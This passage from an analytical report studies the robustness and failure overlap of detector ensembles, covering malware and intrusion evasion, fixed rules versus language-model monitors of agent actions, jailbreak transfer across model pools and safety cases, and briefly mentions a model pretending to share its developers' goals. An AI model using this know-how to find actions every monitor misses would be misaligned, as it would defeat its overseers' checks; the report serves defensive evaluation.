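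However, the same requirement can give the attacker more freedom. Carlini and colleagues point out that a malicious program need not closely resemble the original as long as it still does its job. An experiment that allows only small changes can miss large ones that work. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem in CARE, since some features are harder to change than others and a single distance limit cannot account for that.

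Alatawi's attacks edit scaled connection records without requiring that the edited records correspond to working traffic. Alatawi describes the result as a test of features, not of packets that someone could send. The success rates are therefore useful for comparing detectors, but not for estimating how often a real intruder would get through.

CARE partly enforces the constraint. For network traffic, it changes only the features that the attacker controls and recalculates those that depend on them. For malware, it changes only parts of a file that should not affect what the program does. Zhang and colleagues tested complete altered files against one malware detector, and its detection rate fell from 84.5% to 29.5% under the strongest attack. They did not run an equivalent test with real network packets.

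Even if a test follows careful rules for editing records, an attacker might be unable to produce the resulting traffic. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) gives this warning about a test that keeps packet counts as whole numbers, forbids negative values and leaves the protocol unchanged.

### The argument from secrecy

In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) consider transferred attacks the most realistic threat, because keeping a model secret prevents attacks that need its parameters and limiting queries hinders attacks that learn from its outputs. They use this argument to explain why they study transfer, not to dismiss robustness. But an operator could easily go further and conclude that a detector attackers never see may not need to withstand direct attacks at all.

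One study tested nine attacks on 181 image classifiers, some of which had defences, mostly developed to withstand direct attacks. Under one strong transferred attack on CIFAR-10, undefended models mislabelled 86% of images on average, compared with 29% for defended models, even though the attacker used a more effective substitute model against the defended group. The defences therefore also helped against attackers who had no access to the model.

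Fenaux and colleagues also found that earlier tests had underestimated transferred attacks because they used only undefended substitutes. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack from an undefended substitute raised the error rate by 4.61 percentage points, while the best from a defended substitute raised it by 17.19 points. A low success rate may therefore mean only that the tester chose a poor substitute.

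Secrecy itself still had some value. Fenaux and colleagues used game theory to estimate how much accuracy a defender loses by revealing only whether the model has a defence. The loss was between 0.02 and 1.04 percentage points in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset. When the attacker could also choose the attack, the loss was 0.18 points on one dataset and zero on the other. However, this disclosure gives the attacker very little information, and revealing the model's parameters would reduce accuracy far more.

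Attackers can also use substitutes for what a defender hides, as both *Wild Patterns* (2017), Biggio and Roli's survey of attacks on machine learning, and *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) point out.

### Queries, bought copies and leaks

Secrecy is also hard to maintain for any product on sale. The best evidence comes from antivirus programs and endpoint detection and response (EDR) products, which monitor individual computers instead of network traffic. According to Lawfare, vendors try to keep criminals from buying EDR products, but an underground market sells and rents access to them. The security company SentinelOne, cited by Cyber Daily, says that ransomware groups also pose as legitimate customers. Leaked material from one such group, Black Basta, suggested that its members had tested several vendors' products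 before launching attacks.

Criminals have also been able to pay for antivirus products' detection results without buying the products. The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware* covers the May 2025 seizure of AVCheck, a website where malware developers could check their programs against real antivirus tools. INCIBE's *AVCheck website used as an anti-malware detection tool deactivated* notes that the Dutch police called it one of the most widely used services of its kind. Automation is making such testing easier. ThaiCERT's *Threat Actors Leverage AI to Develop Automated Malware Testing Platform* (2026) describes attackers using AI to test malware against leading EDR products.

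These services undermine query limits, because a vendor cannot easily count queries to a copy of its product that someone else controls. They also let an attacker approximate a joint attack by revising a program until no product on the list detects it.

A leak of the parameters would be worse, since it would allow direct attacks. Carlini and colleagues' conditions for an acceptable secret favour random choices that the detector makes afresh for each input, because these are easy to replace and useless to an attacker once the input has been processed. A fixed random adjustment would be a poor secret, because an attacker could work it out from the detector's answers. Biggio and Roli considered it an open question how much randomness hinders an attacker who is training a substitute detector.

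Limited access arguably still makes attacks take more work, even if it cannot prevent them. The testing laboratory AV-Comparatives explains in *EDR Detection CrowdStrike 2025* (2025) that a single malware sample would be unlikely to get past every product it tests, and that evading them would take a different sample for each. In their survey of diversity as a design principle, Qisheng Zhang and colleagues write that its purpose in security is to keep an attack that worked once from working everywhere, so that the attacker has to redesign it.

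The extra effort matters less to an attacker who can reuse the results against many victims. A ransomware group that buys a copy of a popular product can use what it learns against all of that product's customers. A detector that an organisation has trained on its own traffic is a less attractive target, because there is no copy for sale and a good substitute needs data that resemble that traffic. But if an insider or a leak reveals the detector, only its robustness will slow the attacker down.

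## Fixed rules and language models as checks on agent actions

AI agents use software tools to run commands, change files or send data, and a detector can check each action before it runs. Some detectors are lists of fixed text patterns, and others are language models that read and judge the action. Because the two kinds work so differently, one would expect them to miss different attacks.

Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, gives a reason to expect this. Fixed rules work when the danger is visible in the text, as in a command that deletes an entire disk. They fail when a harmful action looks the same as a harmless one, because a rule that blocks one also blocks the other. For example, reading a password to steal it looks the same as reading it to fix a fault. On one set of cases, adding a pack of rules for cloud computing raised accuracy from 48% to 56%, but left it unchanged in three categories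 that depend on intent. Four language models scored between 83.6% and 85.2% on the same set.

This suggests that language models catch attacks that rules miss. But the rules add nothing if the models also catch everything the rules catch, so checking whether the rules help requires counting the cases that both miss.

### Five detectors and 1,119 actions

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (October 2026), Yang counted them for five detectors. One is a set of 174 text patterns. The others are the language models GPT-5.5, from OpenAI, and Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, from Anthropic. Each detector answers "allow", "warn", "block" or "review", where "review" means that a person decides.

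The 1,119 test actions come from three sets:

- The tuning set has 300 cases, which the project used to develop the rules.
- The project set has 630 cases, which the project team wrote after freezing a version of the rules. As Yang's earlier *AgentTrust* report (2026) explains, when a case exposed a gap, the team added a rule and kept the case.
- The cloud set has 189 cases, mostly from areas that the rules do not target. A language model helped to write them, and an outside annotator confirmed every label.

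Yang measured misses on the 560 of these actions that should be blocked. The models did not see the cases' written descriptions, because 126 of the 560 descriptions contain a word that reveals the answer.

### Two conventions that changed the results

Yang counted misses in two ways because a detector could ask for review instead of blocking or allowing an action. The primary count treats a request for review as a catch, which is reasonable if a person is available to decide, and the strict count treats it as a miss. GPT-5.5 asked for review on 47 of the 560 harmful actions, and no other detector did so more than 17 times. Its miss rate is 1.4% on the primary count and 9.8% on the strict one. Switching between the counts reversed five of the study's conclusions, and each time the primary count made GPT-5.5 look better. The figures below use the strict count unless noted.

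The other convention is to record which model answers each request. Yang asked for Opus 5, but an older version, Opus 4.8, answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those, the log of model names was the only sign of the change. The older version judged 79% of the harmful actions in the cloud set and 32% of those in the tuning set, so an apparent difference between the sets could have come from the change of model.

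Yang had planned to keep only the version that answered the most batches, but that would have left 279 of the 560 harmful actions to analyse, so the main results use all the batches. When the two versions were analysed separately, the correlation (φ) between each version's misses and the rules' misses was close to zero.

An individual detector's miss rate can vary greatly between model versions. On the primary count, Sonnet 5 missed 95 harmful actions, while Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in a later run. The correlations in that run still followed the same pattern as in the main results.

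### Which pairs missed the same cases

For each pair, the table compares the number of harmful actions that both members missed to the number expected if their misses were independent. The expected numbers and the individual values of φ follow from Yang's counts.

| Pair | Missed by both | Expected if independent | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and GPT-5.5 | 10 | 7.7 | 0.04 |
| Rules and Haiku | 14 | 10.6 | 0.05 |
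| Rules and Opus | 7 | 8.5 | −0.02 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 14 | 14.9 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5.5 and Haiku | 31 | 7.5 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus | 27 | 6.0 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 32 | 10.5 | 0.33 |
| Haiku and Opus | 35 | 8.3 | 0.45 |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 52 | 14.5 | 0.50 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 53 | 11.7 | 0.60 |

Multiplying the two miss rates predicts fairly well how many harmful actions the rules and a model both miss, but for two models it predicts only about a fifth to under a third of the true number. The pattern is similar under the primary count, where the rules and Opus jointly miss 1.3% of harmful actions, compared with the predicted 1.4%, while Haiku and Opus jointly miss 5.2%, compared with the predicted 1.1%.

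Yang also expresses each result as an equivalent number of independent detectors:

n = ln P / ln g

P is the joint miss rate and g is the geometric mean of the members' miss rates. Haiku and Opus have a joint miss rate of 6.25% and a geometric mean of 12.2%, so n is 1.32. Two independent detectors would score 2. Two detectors whose misses overlapped as much as possible would score 1 if their miss rates were equal, and slightly more if they were not. Pairs of models score between 1.22 and 1.44, and the rules paired with one model score between 1.86 and 2.09.

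These results do not prove that the rules and the models fail independently. Yang tested this with the odds ratio, which compares a model's odds of missing an action that the rules missed with its odds of missing one that the rules caught. The ratio is 1 if the failures are independent, and a pair passed only if the data showed that its ratio was between 0.5 and 2. No pair passed after correction for multiple tests. On the primary count, the interval for the rules and GPT-5.5 ran from 0.31 to 10.02, so their failures could still be strongly associated.

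Pooling the three sets also hides differences between them. On the primary count, the median φ between the rules and the models was about 0.09 in the project set, 0.10 in the cloud set and −0.08 in the tuning set. No harmful action in the tuning set got past both the rules and any model, but the rules had been developed on those cases. The later patches matter less, because undoing them changed the verdict on only one harmful action in the project set.

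The contrast was weaker on 558 risky code snippets from another team. Yang ran the rules and the three Claude models on them, and every detector missed most of the snippets. On a scale from 0 (misses overlap as much as possible) to 1 (misses are independent), pairs of the rules and a model scored 0.43 to 0.49, and pairs of models scored 0.11 to 0.19. The rules still added more diversity than a second model did, but their misses were no longer close to independent of the models' misses.

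### Hard cases and different vendors

Models may miss some of the same cases simply because those cases are hard, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. To estimate this effect, Yang rated each case's difficulty by how many detectors outside the pair missed it, then compared joint misses among equally hard cases. When only the other two models were used to rate difficulty, it explained 61.8% of the excess joint misses, or 53.9% on the primary count. Including the rules lowered these figures to 48.1% and 31.8%. The data therefore do not establish how much of the overlap comes from difficulty, and the unexplained remainder does not prove that the models share a flaw.

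*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models on how sentences relate to each other, and measured a related shortfall, which is how far the models' majority vote fell below what independent voters would achieve. It attributed only 6.8% of this shortfall to difficulty, which it rated by how much 100 human annotators disagreed. A case that people find easy can still be hard for every model, so the two estimates may differ largely because they use different definitions of difficulty.

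Operators often hope to get diversity by using models from different companies. GPT-5.5 overlapped a little less with the Claude models than they did with one another, but its answers came from an older run with no record of the date or exact version. For a cleaner comparison, Yang tested a DeepSeek model on the 431 harmful actions in the project and cloud sets. Adding this third vendor brought no clear gain in diversity. The DeepSeek model's φ with the other four models ranged from 0.40 to 0.50, highest with GPT-5.5, while its φ with the rules was 0.06.

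Other tasks show the same tendency. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, but accurate models from different companies also shared many errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

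Kohli's nine models came from seven families and had an average φ of 0.391. Under a standard formula for correlated samples, they are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. None of these other studies tested attack detection, but together with the DeepSeek result they give little reason to expect independence from a change of vendor.

### What an added detector catches

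φ describes a pair, but an operator who already runs several detectors needs to know which of the remaining misses a new one would catch. Yang answered this case by case. The method is to list the harmful actions that every current member misses and count how many of them the new detector stops.

An ensemble of Haiku, Opus and Sonnet under the any-alarm rule, counting only "block" as an alarm, misses 32 of the 560 harmful actions, or 5.7%. Adding the fixed rules catches 28 of those 32 and lowers the miss rate to 0.7%. Adding GPT-5.5 instead catches 13 and lowers it to 3.4%.

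On its own, GPT-5.5 misses fewer harmful actions than the rules do (9.8% compared with 13.9%). But of the 32 harmful actions that three other models all missed, GPT-5.5 misses 59%, about six times its usual rate, while the rules miss 12.5%, close to their usual rate.

The advantage almost disappears on the primary count, where the three models miss 26 actions. The rules catch 22 of these and GPT-5.5 catches 21. Eight of GPT-5.5's catches are requests for review, which help only if someone acts on them.

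Yang repeated the calculation for all four possible trios of models and added up the catches. On the strict count, the rules' catches totalled 86 and the fourth model's 22. On the primary count, the totals were 31 and 21. These totals exaggerate the rules' lead in distinct cases, because an action that the rules catch and all four models miss is counted once for each trio, while the fourth model's totals contain no repeats. The published counts imply that the rules caught 35 different actions on the strict count and 22 on the primary count.

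Making a detector more accurate does not necessarily help the ensemble. Adding the pack of cloud rules lowered the rules' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but caught none of the actions that a trio of models had missed. In the cloud set, all four models caught every harmful action that the pack newly blocked. By contrast, a crude list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of harmful actions on its own but added 9 catches across the four trios.

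The rules missed 52.9% of harmful actions in the cloud set, so even if their misses were independent of a model's, they would still let through about half of the harmful actions the model missed there.

*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) includes a similar count for a scanner that missed 615 of 731 malicious agent sessions. One learned detector missed 49 of those 615, and another, based on the language model Qwen, missed 155.

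Each added check can also produce false positives. In Yang's earlier tests on the project set, having a DeepSeek model check every action that the rules did not block lowered the miss rate from 6.4% to 0.3% but raised the false-positive rate from 2.1% to 4.8%.

In *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the extra false alarms from combining detectors can outweigh the benefit. They compared 11 tools that look for malicious code in npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. Pairs that used different methods generally did better than pairs that used the same one. But adding one tool to another with a different method caught 665 more malicious packages and raised 6,015 more false alarms, so only about half of the pair's alarms were correct. Two learned detectors that examined different features of the code worked well together, while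 two that used the same 140 features gained nothing from being combined. The features a detector examined were therefore a better guide to its value than whether it used rules or learning.

### What a direct test would add

Some of Yang's test actions contain disguised commands, but nobody optimised the actions to get past a particular detector. The project instead fitted the rules to the actions, developing them on one set and patching them after testing on another. In a transfer matrix, these actions would need their own row for attacks with no particular target. The study therefore measures diversity on a given set of cases, much as Knight and Leveson did for programs, and does not measure robustness. Yang warns that a score near 2 does not show protection against an attacker who looks for actions that both detectors miss.

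A direct test would start with an attacker who knows the rules. Yang accepts that such an attacker could write a harmful action that matches none of them. If this always worked, the rules paired with Opus would miss every harmful action that Opus missed. If Opus's miss rate stayed at its present 10.9%, the pair would miss 61 of 560 harmful actions instead of 7. The real rate could be higher or lower, because rewriting an action to avoid the rules may also change how Opus judges it. The test would have to score the same actions on both detectors and confirm that they still do the intended harm.

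The models need to be tested against attacks aimed directly at them, with a stated limit on the number of attempts. When Yang had the Claude models judge actions one at a time instead of in batches of ten, between 6% and 12% of their results on the primary count switched between catch and miss. An attacker who can try again may benefit from that instability.

Measuring the success rate of a joint attack on the rules and Opus would also require running one, because the strongest-member bound gives only an upper limit. The 7 shared misses in this collection do not narrow the possible range, but they show that some harmful actions get past both checks, even though nobody was searching for actions that would.

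## Counting how many attacks break a pool of models

In a joint attack, the attacker looks for one input that beats every member of an ensemble. Attacking many separate targets is easier, because the attacker can prepare several attacks and use each one where it works. The number of attacks needed depends on how much the targets' weaknesses overlap.

Security researchers use "monoculture", a term from farming, for a population whose members all share the same weakness. If all the computers in a network run the same software, for example, a single exploit can compromise them all. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising the idea for algorithms in 2021, and describes the hypothesis that models with shared components or training data fail on the same cases.

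### The definition and a small example

Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose a way to count the attacks. Take a pool of M models, a starting case such as a harmful request, and a budget for altering it. Then choose the share of the pool that the attacker wants to break, called the coverage. If k* is the smallest number of distinct attacks that together reach this coverage, then

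systemic adversarial robustness = k*/M

A model counts as broken if at least one of the attacks works on it. If no set of attacks reaches the required coverage, the score is 1. The score is defined for one starting case at a time, and the published results are averages over many cases.

Here are two invented pools of four models, A to D, with every attack that works on them.

| Attack | Breaks in the first pool | Breaks in the second pool |
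|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | A |
| 2 | D | B |
| 3 | B | C |
| 4 | C | D |

In the first pool, three models share a weakness. Attacks 1 and 2 together break all four models, so the score at full coverage is 2/4, or 0.5. At 75% coverage, attack 1 is enough, so the score is 0.25. The second pool has no shared weakness, and its scores are 1 and 0.75. A direct attack on any single model succeeds in both pools, so individual attack success rates cannot distinguish them.

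At full coverage, the second pool scores 1, but so would a pool that no attack could break at all. A high score therefore means either that the weaknesses are scattered or that at least some models are hard to break, and only the individual success rates can distinguish the two.

### Estimating the count

Nobody can list every possible attack on a real model, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimate k* with a greedy procedure:

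1. Run a joint attack on the whole pool.
2. Keep the resulting input and cross off every model that it breaks.
3. Run a new joint attack on the models that remain, and repeat until the crossed-off models reach the chosen coverage.
4. If a joint attack breaks none of the remaining models, attack one of them alone. If that fails too, set the model aside as unbreakable.

Finding the fewest attacks that together break enough of the pool is a version of the set cover problem, in which each attack corresponds to the set of models it breaks. Computing the exact minimum is NP-hard in general.

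Taking the biggest set first can use more attacks than necessary. Suppose one attack breaks models 1, 2 and 3, a second breaks 4, 5 and 6, and a third breaks 1, 2, 4 and 5. The greedy procedure starts with the third attack because it breaks four models. It then needs both of the others to break models 3 and 6, so it uses three attacks when those two alone would have broken all six models.

There is a limit to this waste. If τ is the number of models to break and k̂ is the greedy count, then

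k* ≤ k̂ ≤ (1 + (ln τ)/α) · k*

Here α describes the quality of the joint attack. At every step, the attack must break at least α times as many models as the best possible input would. With eight models and a perfect attack (α = 1), the greedy count is at most about 3.1 times the true minimum. With α = 0.5, the factor is about 5.2. These limits are loose for a small pool. Breaking eight models one at a time takes at most eight attacks, so even with a perfect attack the formula gives no useful limit once the true minimum reaches three.

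The more serious problem is that nobody knows α. An efficient attack with any guaranteed α above zero would solve neural network verification, which is also NP-hard. The guarantee therefore accounts for the loss from choosing attacks greedily, but not for weaknesses the search misses. In the first invented pool, a search that missed attack 1 would find only attacks that break one model each, giving the pool a score of 1 when its true score is 0.5.

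Missing some attacks in the search can only make a pool look safer than it is, because k* is at most the size of any set of attacks that reaches the required coverage. But a comparison between two pools can be wrong in either direction, since the search may work better on one than on the other.

### Three pools of digit classifiers

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tested the measure on three pools of 20 classifiers of handwritten digits. The models in the least varied pool differed only in their random starting values. Models in the middle pool also differed in their training samples and training methods. The most varied pool added different architectures, including several kinds of convolutional network. Average accuracy on unaltered digits was between 98.0% and 99.2%.

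The most varied pool had the highest systemic robustness. Its lead was substantial when the attacker could change each pixel by at most 5% of its range, and it still led when the attacker could make larger changes.

A measure of diversity should give this result, but other factors could also explain it. The convolutional networks may have been harder to break individually, and with such a small budget, some images may have had no working attack against some models. Those images would raise the score even if the pool's weaknesses overlapped just as much.

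The next experiment comes closer to isolating diversity. A larger network, the teacher, labelled 240,000 images of digits, and the 20 models in the most varied pool continued training on those labels, a process called distillation. The individual attack success rate barely changed, but breaking 85% of the pool, or 17 models, took substantially fewer attacks because the models now shared more of their weaknesses.

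### Language models with a shared teacher

The same group then distilled pools of language models on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. They used harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and a joint attack that searched for text to add to each request. A model counted as broken if an automatic judge labelled its answer harmful.

One pool contained ten small models with 135 million to 5 billion parameters. At 85% coverage, which here means nine of the ten models, systemic robustness fell by 15.0% during distillation, while individual robustness fell by 5.3%. Systemic robustness had dropped significantly after a twentieth of one pass through the training data, and individual robustness took about three times as long to do so.

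Such an update can make the pool less diverse while barely changing each model's robustness. An operator who retested each model separately would then see little difference, even though an attacker would need noticeably fewer attacks to break most of the pool.

However, lost diversity may not explain all of the difference between 15.0% and 5.3%. Suppose ten models each withstand every attack on 10% of requests, independently of one another. On about 26% of requests, at least two models withstand every attack, so no set of attacks can break nine. If individual robustness falls by 5.3%, to 9.47%, the share of such requests falls by about 8%, even though the models are still independent. The systemic score counts each of these requests as 1, so it can also fall faster than individual robustness without any loss of diversity. The digit experiment is better evidence of lost diversity, because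 individual attack success hardly changed.

Two other pools went through a second round of distillation, on outputs from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. One had five Qwen models and one Llama model, and the other had eight models from five developers. The table shows the average number of attacks needed per request, with the published scores for majorities converted into counts.

| Pool and coverage | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Opus 4.6 as well |
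|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models, all broken | 5.408 | 4.072 | 3.824 |
| Eight models, five broken | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Six models, all broken | 3.258 | 3.072 | 1.728 |
| Six models, four broken | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

Every pool became easier to break, and the trend was the same with other attack methods. DeepSeek-R1 caused most of the drop in robustness in the larger pool and Opus caused most of it in the smaller one, so neither teacher was consistently worse. However, Opus was always the second teacher, so its effect on models not already trained with DeepSeek-R1 is unknown.

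These averages can also fall for two different reasons: the models lose diversity, or they lose robustness. A request on which some model never broke counts as eight attacks in the larger pool and six in the smaller one. If further training made that model breakable, the average would fall even if no two models came to share a weakness. The six-model pool started from base models without safety training, which often continue a text instead of answering a question. Distillation may have taught them to give answers that the judge could recognise as harmful.

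It is also unclear how much of the effect depends on the models sharing a teacher. Researchers could test this by comparing these pools with one in which each model trains for equally long on outputs from a different teacher.

There is independent evidence that a teacher model passes on its weaknesses. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found that training a model on harmless answers from a model of another family made attacks transfer between the two more often. When both models came from the same family, this training barely changed how similar they were.

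### Shared data and shared ancestry

Models can also share training data without sharing a teacher. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes them fail on the same prompts. The study started with 75 language models, three for each of 25 collections of training text. The three came from separate runs of pretraining, the long first stage of training, which differed only in their random starting values and the order of the text. Two copies of each model then received the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy, which made 150 models in all.

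Chang and colleagues gave the models about 3,200 jailbreak prompts, which wrap a harmful request in wording meant to get around safety training. They recorded how often each model failed to refuse each prompt and correlated these rates between models.

| What two models shared | Correlation | How often one model's best prompts worked on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 99% |
| Training text, but not the run | 0.811 | 93% |
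| Neither | 0.779 | 92% |

For the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model, the last column compares success on the other model with success on the first.

Sharing a pretraining run mattered far more than sharing text. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that two Llama models, one built on the other, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. The training text had more influence on how often a model broke, accounting for 49% of the variation between models.

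Retraining a detector on the same data lowers the correlation, but the last column suggests that the practical gain is small, since the best prompts for one model worked almost as well on a model from another run. The 0.779 figure is also for related models, because all 150 had the same architecture and safety training. Some of that correlation reflects differences in how difficult the prompts are, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, since some prompts break nearly every model and others almost none.

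The models had at most a billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. The automatic judge also missed many refusals, so it put the average failure rate at 53%, which an audit lowered to 28%. But the authors' own labels for four of the models confirmed that models from the same run were more alike.

The prompts were fixed in advance, so these correlations describe shared failures on one set of cases. They do not show how many attacks an optimiser would need to break all 75 original runs.

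Detectors might lose diversity in the same ways, for instance if several were trained on labels from one language model or built from one base model. But these experiments tested systems that answered requests or recognised digits, not detectors.

### What the count means for an ensemble of detectors

The count also means something different for an ensemble. An attacker who needs three attacks to break every model in a pool of separate models can send all three and succeed. Under the any-alarm rule, the same three attacks may all fail, because a single attack has to get past every detector.

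Such an ensemble therefore corresponds to one extreme of the measure, where a single input beats the whole pool, so the coverage is 100%, the count is 1 and the score is 1/M. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite earlier work that makes the same point: an attacker who targets a property shared by all the members can beat the ensemble with the effort of beating one. If the true count is two or more, no single input evades all the detectors, so whether the count is two or eight makes no difference to the ensemble.

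An average count can hide how often an ensemble fails. Suppose four detectors have an average count of 2 at full coverage. If every case needs exactly two attacks, the ensemble stops everything. But if two-thirds of the cases need one attack and the rest need four, the average is still 2 and the ensemble fails on two-thirds of them.

The published averages don't show how often a single attack breaks the whole pool. In the eight-model pool, an average of 5.408 means that the search found such an attack for at most 37% of requests. After both rounds of distillation, the limit is 60%. Both averages are compatible with 0%, and a better search might find more such attacks. An operator using the measure for an ensemble should report the share of cases with a count of 1 instead of the average.

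Other combination rules change how many members an attacker must beat, but the attacker must still beat them with a single input. Under majority voting, that input must beat more than half of the members. After both rounds of distillation, breaking four of the six models took 1.1 attacks on average, so one input was nearly always enough. Six detectors with similar results would give almost no protection by majority vote, even if some of them were hard to beat.

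An older measure from network security is closer to the any-alarm case. Wang, Jajodia and colleagues (2014) count how many unknown vulnerabilities an attacker would need to compromise a network's assets. They treat a larger count as safer because an attacker is less likely to have many usable vulnerabilities at once. In Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' measure, the attacker does not need all the attacks at once, because the first one breaks at least one model.

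The count is most directly useful for detectors when each organisation relies on a different one. AV-Comparatives holds that an attacker would need a different sample to evade each antivirus product, which implies a count close to the number of products. If the count were low, an attacker could reuse a few samples against most of the market. A high count would slow the attacker down, but each organisation would still depend on the robustness of its own detector.

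## What each measurement lets a safety claim say

Operators measure detectors partly to convince others that a system is safe enough to use, and engineers call a written argument for this a safety case. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition from a British defence standard, which requires a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers of aircraft, medical devices and defence software already have to make safety cases and bear the burden of proof.

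A safety case divides one broad claim into narrower ones that evidence can settle. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) does this for a hypothetical AI assistant. The broad claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards in place, does not raise the risk of some large-scale harm above a set threshold. One narrower claim is that the people who tested the safeguards were more skilled than the attackers the developer expects.

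Many safety arguments also rely on defence in depth. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines this as using several layers of independent safeguards, so that if one fails, the others still prevent harm. For example, a developer might train a model to refuse harmful requests and filter its inputs and outputs. An ensemble of detectors under the any-alarm rule is one form of defence in depth.

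The 2025 edition compares the idea to protection against infectious disease. Vaccines, masks and hand-washing are all imperfect, but together they can reduce infections substantially. The comparison fits accidents and careless attackers better than determined attackers, who, unlike a virus, can search for an input that every layer misses.

### Do layers help only if their failures differ?

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) argue that defence in depth works only to the extent that the layers fail in different conditions. They imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, that probability is 10%, the same as for a single technique, so the other nine add no protection.

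They then compared seven techniques for aligning AI systems with human intentions, and judged which of seven general conditions could make each one fail. For example, a model might learn early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals, or checking an answer might be no easier than producing it. Three inexpensive techniques, which train a model on feedback from humans, from other AI systems or from a weaker supervisor, are vulnerable to the same five conditions. By contrast, the only clear weakness shared by training models to debate each other and adjusting a model's internal representations is that the model may generalise from its training in dangerous ways.

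The arithmetic is right, but it covers only the two extremes. Suppose that in a share c of cases something makes every layer fail at once, and that in all other cases each layer fails independently with probability q. Then n layers all fail with probability

c + (1 − c)qⁿ

If c is 1% and each layer still fails 10% of the time overall, q is about 9.1%. The correlation between any two layers' failures is then only about 0.09, which could easily be mistaken for independence in a small test. But all ten layers fail together in 1% of cases, a hundred million times as often as they would if they were independent. Three layers would fail together in 1.07% of cases, so the other seven add almost nothing. Going from one layer to three still cuts failures from 10% to about 1%, so adding layers can help a lot even if they share some failures.

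Dung and Mai also recommend that researchers often favour techniques that fail differently from the rest over more reliable ones that fail in the same cases. Whether the less reliable technique is better depends on the miss rates. Suppose an existing detector misses 10% of attacks. Adding one that misses 30%, independently of the first, lowers the share of attacks that both miss to 3%. Adding one that misses only 5%, all of them attacks that the first also misses, lowers it to 5%, so the less reliable detector is the better choice. But if the more reliable one missed only 2%, it would be the better choice even if the first detector also missed all of those attacks.

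Dung and Mai's comparison of conditions cannot supply these numbers, because two techniques that are vulnerable to the same condition may still fail in different cases, just as four of Knight and Leveson's programs contained the same mistake but rarely failed on the same input. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it is most useful for deciding which combinations to test.

Their argument is also only about diversity. It explains what one more layer adds, but an ensemble with no diversity can still be safe if one member withstands every attack.

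### How the two properties get confused

A common safety claim is that three filters that each stop 90% of attacks will together stop 99.9%. The first error is multiplying the three miss rates, which assumes that the filters fail independently. The second is relying on the 90% figure, which usually comes from attacks that weren't aimed at these filters, to predict how well they would stop an attacker who targets them. Counting the attacks that all three filters miss corrects the first error and gives a better estimate of diversity, but it still provides no evidence of robustness.

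The glossary definition of defence in depth makes the first mistake easy because it includes independence. A developer who installs three safeguards can use the term without checking whether they fail independently. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of safety in AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, is more careful and recommends layers that rely on "partially independent observations, models, and authority", so that one corrupted component does not defeat them all.

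Critics cannot conclude that layers are useless together just because each is easy to break. The layers' weaknesses would also have to overlap, though developers cannot assume that the overlap is small.

### Four claims about an ensemble

The measurements in the earlier cases support four different claims. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What would refute it |
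|---|---|---|
| Members catch known attacks | Tests on existing attacks that nobody used to build or tune the detectors | A clearly higher miss rate on a fresh sample of the same kinds of attack |
| Members catch attacks built against one another | A transfer matrix in which the attacks beat their own targets | Attacks aimed at one member, within the same budget, that often get past the others |
| Each member withstood direct attack | Strong attacks optimised against each member at its working threshold | One attack within the budget that beats a member more often than claimed |
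| The assembled ensemble withstood joint attack | Strong attacks optimised against the whole system as it will run | One attack within the budget, from any source, that beats the ensemble more often than claimed |

The claims become stronger as the attacks come closer to what a capable attacker would do to the real system. A stronger claim does not always imply the weaker ones, since an ensemble may withstand a joint attack even if each member is easy to beat alone. Tests of separate members cannot replace a joint attack because, even where the strongest-member bound applies, they cannot reveal mistakes in how the operator connected the members. A safety case for a running system should therefore include a joint attack.

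"Withstood" is in the past tense because these tests only show that particular attacks failed. Pang and colleagues' ensemble, for example, resisted attacks fairly well until Tramèr and colleagues searched more thoroughly for ones that worked. A developer can strengthen the claim by describing the search for attacks in detail, letting outside attackers test the system and reporting the checks for weak attacks described earlier.

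### One ensemble, four results

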